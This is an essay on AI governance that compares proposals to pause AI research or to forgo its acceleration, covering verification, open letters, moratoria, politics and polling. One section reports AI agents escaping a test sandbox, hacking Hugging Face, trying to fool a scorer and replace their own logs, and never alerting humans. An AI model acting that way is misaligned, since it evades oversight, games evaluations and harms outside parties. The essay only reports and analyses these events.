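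Leicht doubts that embedded evaluators could keep up if AI systems were building their successors quickly. He has the same doubt about laws that depend on quarterly reports, since a lot could go wrong between two reports in 2027. Under California's bill, reports would be monthly. In the earlier example where each doubling of software comes faster than the last, two full doublings would happen between the second monthly report and the third.

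### What could a rival state check?

A foreign government is unlikely to be allowed to station an inspector inside an AI company, because someone with an employee's access could learn how to copy the company's methods or help steal the model itself. Plan A addresses this by publishing the research, so that there is less to steal. The data centres that serve customers would stay private.

A rival can count chips more easily than it can count uses of AI. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Equipment to verify what those data centres were doing would cost a few billion dollars at first, and perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Plan A argues that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

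The hidden 1% of the world's chips could still matter if software improved enough. If programs became 32 times as efficient, those chips could do what 32% of the world's chips could do at the start. The declared data centres would have improved too, so the cheater would not necessarily be ahead. But an agreement meant to keep anyone from building a particular kind of AI would fail if 1% of the chips were enough to build it.

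A waiting period would be among the hardest rules for a rival to verify, because the rival would need to know which model did which job. A cap on research computing is easier to verify if equipment can distinguish research from serving customers. A complete halt to research would be easier still to verify.

Much of this equipment needs more work. The 1,386 laboratory employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow with it. Starting with American companies would also let auditors practise on companies that have to admit them.

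### Are the easiest rules also the easiest to evade?

Leicht thinks input limits are easy to agree to and fairly easy to game. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same weakness.

A narrow ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would have a similar problem. Companies could support it without giving up much, then comply by having a manager approve each step. A broader ban on all use of AI in AI research would be harder to evade, since a single log entry could be enough to prove a violation. But companies would fight it because their engineers would lose the AI assistants they use now.

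Some rules, such as the American ban on supersonic flight over land, are easy to pass and hard to evade. A similar limit on AI research would have to forbid something as conspicuous as a sonic boom. The start of a very large training run might qualify because the run uses many chips for a long time, but using one model rather than another to design an experiment is not conspicuous enough.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the bluntest rule first among their four options, partly because it is so simple. Under a temporary pause, companies could be required to use all their computing power to serve customers, and any research use that an auditor found would be a violation. Judging by the earlier cases, this would also be the hardest of the four to pass, because it would stop work that the companies do every day. Their most refined option, a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors,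 would let companies do much more but would require the most preparation and judgement.

Leicht expects politicians to choose a blunt rule anyway if they become frightened before anyone has made a subtler one workable. He imagines them shutting a laboratory or two, or calling in the chief executives to tell them that self-improvement is now banned. That would reverse the usual order of difficulty, as accidents and scares sometimes did in other fields.

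## How have the two kinds of AI restraint fared in politics?

The first proposal to restrain AI that attracted wide attention was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Longterm Wiki describes the letter as a landmark in the public debate but notes that critics doubted anyone could enforce it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign, and no major laboratory paused.

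OpenAI rejected the pause even though it may have had little to lose. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so the six-month pause might have ended without stopping anything. The next month he did sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, as did Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it included no request for action and placed no obligation on the companies.

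In October 2025 FLI tried again, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right. This prohibition was a refusal, though it sounds harsher than a pause, because nobody had a superintelligence to give up. People could sign it and keep every AI product they used, which may help explain why the coalition was so broad. But the heads of the leading laboratories again did not sign, since several of them were trying to build superintelligence, and the statement did not lead to a ban.

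### Moratoria on data centres

Some governments have stopped companies from building data centres, usually for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and began allowing a few again in 2022. Amsterdam paused approvals for a year in 2019. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin until a 2025 policy required them to provide their own generating capacity. In the United States, Coweta County in Georgia stopped taking applications for 180 days in May 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium that December.

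The moratoria that took effect are all freezes, and they fit the pattern from the earlier cases. A data centre needs a permit or a grid connection, so officials can block it by doing nothing. Neighbours can see its effects on noise, water and electricity. A company blocked in one county can usually build in another, so a freeze is easier to pass but does little to slow AI, much as Sweden's tax moved share trading to London.

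A national moratorium would be a much bigger restraint, and the federal government has been moving in the opposite direction. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that in September 2026 President Trump supported building more data centers.

### A letter that asked for tools

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026, asked for much less than either FLI statement. It called on the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet or say what pace would be too fast.

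On the first day 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* listed 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The letter had unusually senior support, including from Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that the signers made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies.

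Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Altman's statement that OpenAI also helped shape the text. A company that may one day have to obey a restraint is more likely to endorse a request it helped write.

People who disagreed about slowing down could sign the same letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It includes comments from an Anthropic employee who did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and from an OpenAI employee who feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many signers and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

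The letter is poor evidence that people prefer forgoing acceleration to slowing down, because the tools could be used for either and nobody had to give up anything by signing.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence, thought this vagueness had a drawback. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports his complaint that the public can take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean AI models that hack other companies, while the signers may mean AI that replaces humanity. He also objected to the letter's mention of security measures, which he thinks would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence but make the problem look manageable by ordinary means.

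### The attack on Hugging Face

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed an accident that may explain the letter's success better than its wording does. The company had been testing how well its AI agents could break into software. According to Nolan, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger unreleased model escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

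Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer, according to a six-day investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Most people had at first assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that the agents already knew how to work out the answers. They believed that the scorer would read their records to check that they had solved the problems in the intended way, but it didn't check the records at all.

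Some agents ended their own runs early to help the others, and some tried to replace the logs of their actions. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about hacking or cheating, and none of those agents did. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Campaigns for early restraint usually lack a victim, but this one now had a company that could describe what had happened to it. The attack showed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but it did not show that AI research was going too fast. Amodei connected the loss of control to the pace of research in September, when he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On that view, slower progress would give companies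 time to fix the agents' behaviour before the agents became more capable.

Others saw the same attack as a reason to spread capable AI more widely. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to rely on Chinese ones. Nvidia responded by forming an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools.

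### Did the wording or the attack win support?

By September the demand had become firmer. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes his proposal as deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve. Within a day, leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with him.

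| Proposal | What it asked for | Timing | Response of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, March 2023 | A pause at once | Before the attack | Leading companies declined |
| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | A way to coordinate a pause later | Before the attack | Anthropic alone |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools to pace AI later | One week after OpenAI's disclosure | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
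| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower progress | Under eight weeks after the disclosure | Leaders of four companies agreed |

Support among company leaders grew when the demand became firmer, which suggests that gentle wording was not the main reason for the letter's success. The June essay and the July letter also called for nearly the same thing, a means of slowing down later, yet OpenAI publicly joined in only after its own agents had escaped. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

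However, the Council on Foreign Relations lists the attack first among three causes of the shift in opinion. The others were an Anthropic report that users had sought help with research relevant to bioweapons, and the gradual effect of more warnings and more people using AI. New models also came out that summer. The letter can't have been purely a reaction to the attack, since one week is very little time to draft a text that rival companies will accept and collect more than a thousand signatures.

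Wang (2026) also thinks that the campaign was planned. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in a Stanford student newspaper, traces links between the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Shared backgrounds and donors don't show that the signers were insincere. If the organisers did plan the letter before the attack, though, the attack probably helped them collect signatures but didn't give them the idea.

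The letter's request seems to have mattered more than the word "pacing". Dean Ball criticised the 2025 statement for not explaining how a moratorium would work. By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI and had signed the letter, which asked only for that to be worked out. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* likewise gives much of the credit to the distinction between preparing to intervene and intervening. The attack probably explains most of the letter's timing and reach, while the modest request explains how people with such different views could all sign it.

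### If America slows, will China?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that America can't pause because China won't has become the administration's main answer to calls for restraint. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same concern about the July letter, asking why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

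Bessent's argument is strong against a unilateral slowdown, and the letter's signers largely accept it, which is why they asked for an international effort. One signer, an OpenAI robotics researcher, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advance. The argument is weaker against an agreement that the United States and China can both verify, because it assumes that China would refuse one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that a deal could begin with just those two countries, since many others would probably follow.

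The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced limits how fast either country develops it. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China stressed human control in its account. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side published this in a written statement.

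### Why don't the companies just stop?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the signers who run AI companies "could just stop." Anthropic had argued earlier that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead and the world would be no better prepared.

Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3. If a government fines each racer 2 points, a laboratory scores 2 if it races alone and 0 if both race, so each now does better by slowing down. A company can therefore sincerely lobby for a rule that makes it slow down, even if it wouldn't slow down without the rule.

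The example works only if the companies really would prefer that everyone slowed down, and their behaviour gives mixed evidence of that. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned public share sale. Altman did postpone OpenAI's, citing safety. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in several states (Axios).

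Investors also have reason to resist restraint. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the American stock market's value depended on expectations about AI. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay, although nobody had passed a law or cancelled a model. To investors, as to the medallion owners, even a proposal to forgo future gains looked like a loss.

### Who would benefit from a rule?

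David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the law that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Many investors had made the same accusation in the summer. Rules can protect established companies, as taxi permits did, and a limit on how fast everyone may improve could stop a challenger from overtaking the leaders.

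The details of Amodei's plan make it less convincing to charge that the leading companies want strict rules as a barrier to competitors. His law wouldn't apply to small companies until they reached the frontier, and a wait after each big improvement would hold back the leading company most. OpenAI's lobbying against audits is also hard to reconcile with that charge. But Wang reports that the sponsors of two AI bills introduced in July had both accepted donations from Anthropic, so suspicion about the company's influence won't disappear. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answered the investors differently. He wrote that a slowdown might be bad for their portfolios, but the current pace could be worse for everyone else.

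Karpf also distrusts the companies but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but objects that a company would be designing the rules for its own industry. His main example is the embedded evaluator. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, he expects many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry paid them well, they would depend on it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from the energy company Enron while failing to expose its fraud.

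Amodei's November plan would partly address this by making evaluators a legal requirement, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem of pay. Karpf also mentions an alternative from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. This wouldn't require waiting for Congress, but liability comes after the harm, so it would do little to reassure anyone worried about an irreversible loss of control.

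### What governments have done

The strictest binding measure of the summer came from export controls rather than from any of these campaigns. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply. The government therefore briefly took away products that people already had, which the earlier cases suggest should be among the hardest kinds of restraint to impose. Federal officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

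As with the halts to virus research, officials could act without a new law from Congress. But these restrictions covered access to finished models, not the speed of research on the next ones.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to build in a way for people to shut an AI system down. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. Requiring a kill switch would not forgo acceleration, and the switch would slow AI only if someone used it.

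Proposals to restrain development itself followed Coxon's resignation. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Some members disliked the idea because the committee could take work from existing ones, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. One senior Democrat liked it because colleagues on the committee could learn about AI for everyone else.

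The House leadership showed much less urgency. With four working days left before a six-week recess, Speaker Mike Johnson used the week for a bill on data centres. Some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Others spoke of AI as a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank Center for American Progress was still calling in November for a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, so even a committee, the step before legislation, was still only a proposal.

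The White House preferred a promise. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
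- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outsider checks it again.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

None of the four limits how fast a company may go or how much research it may hand to AI. The accord creates no new legal requirements either. Trump called it "morally binding" and wants the companies to police themselves, though according to the text, laws might eventually make sense. Amodei and Sacks could both support the accord because it left open the question they disagreed on. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

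The White House has also proposed a framework for federal AI law that would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). That could block the bills in California, where legislators have gone further than Congress. But the framework too is only a proposal, so for now the states can continue legislating.

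Demands to limit acceleration have won more support than demands for a pause, including endorsements from two companies and the backing of most of the industry's leaders. But neither kind of demand has produced a binding national rule on the pace of AI research. Demands to limit acceleration also became popular just as a frightening accident made every kind of restraint more popular, so the endorsements are weak evidence of which kind is easier to turn into law.

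### What polls would have to ask

Polls show broad support for restraint, but they usually combine questions that should be asked separately. The Center for AI Safety reported on a poll of 2,000 people, released by the Future of Life Institute with its October 2025 statement, in which about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. This result combines people who want a permanent ban with those who only want proof of safety and control first, a condition few would object to. It also concerns a finished technology, not the use of AI to speed up research.

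In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. In the poll, 72% preferred slowing AI development down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Voters satisfied with the existing pace might well choose "slow down" when the alternative is "speed up", so the 72% could include many people who only want to forgo acceleration.

A survey experiment could test whether people find it easier to forgo acceleration than to accept a slowdown. All participants would read about a rule that limits AI to improving by 10 points a year on some index. Half would read that AI improves by 10 points a year now and would speed up to 20 without the rule. The other half would read that AI already improves by 20 points a year and would stay at that pace without the rule. The rule holds progress to 10 points instead of 20 in both versions, so the only difference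 is whether people lose a pace they already have. Higher support in the first group would mean that people find it easier to forgo acceleration.

The same survey could test the other explanations for the July letter's success. A random half of the respondents would see the rule described as "pacing" AI, and the rest would see it described as "restricting" AI. In a separate random split, half would first read a short account of the Hugging Face attack. With 1,600 respondents, each comparison would be between two groups of 800. That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points, roughly the gap in the Swiss double ballots. Testing whether reading about the attack changes the effect of the baseline by that much would take about four times as many respondents.

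Such an experiment would measure only what voters think before any campaigning, so researchers should repeat it after respondents have read the strongest arguments from each side, including Bessent's warning about China. Support for forgoing acceleration might fall as far as support for slowing down once people imagine a rival that does neither.
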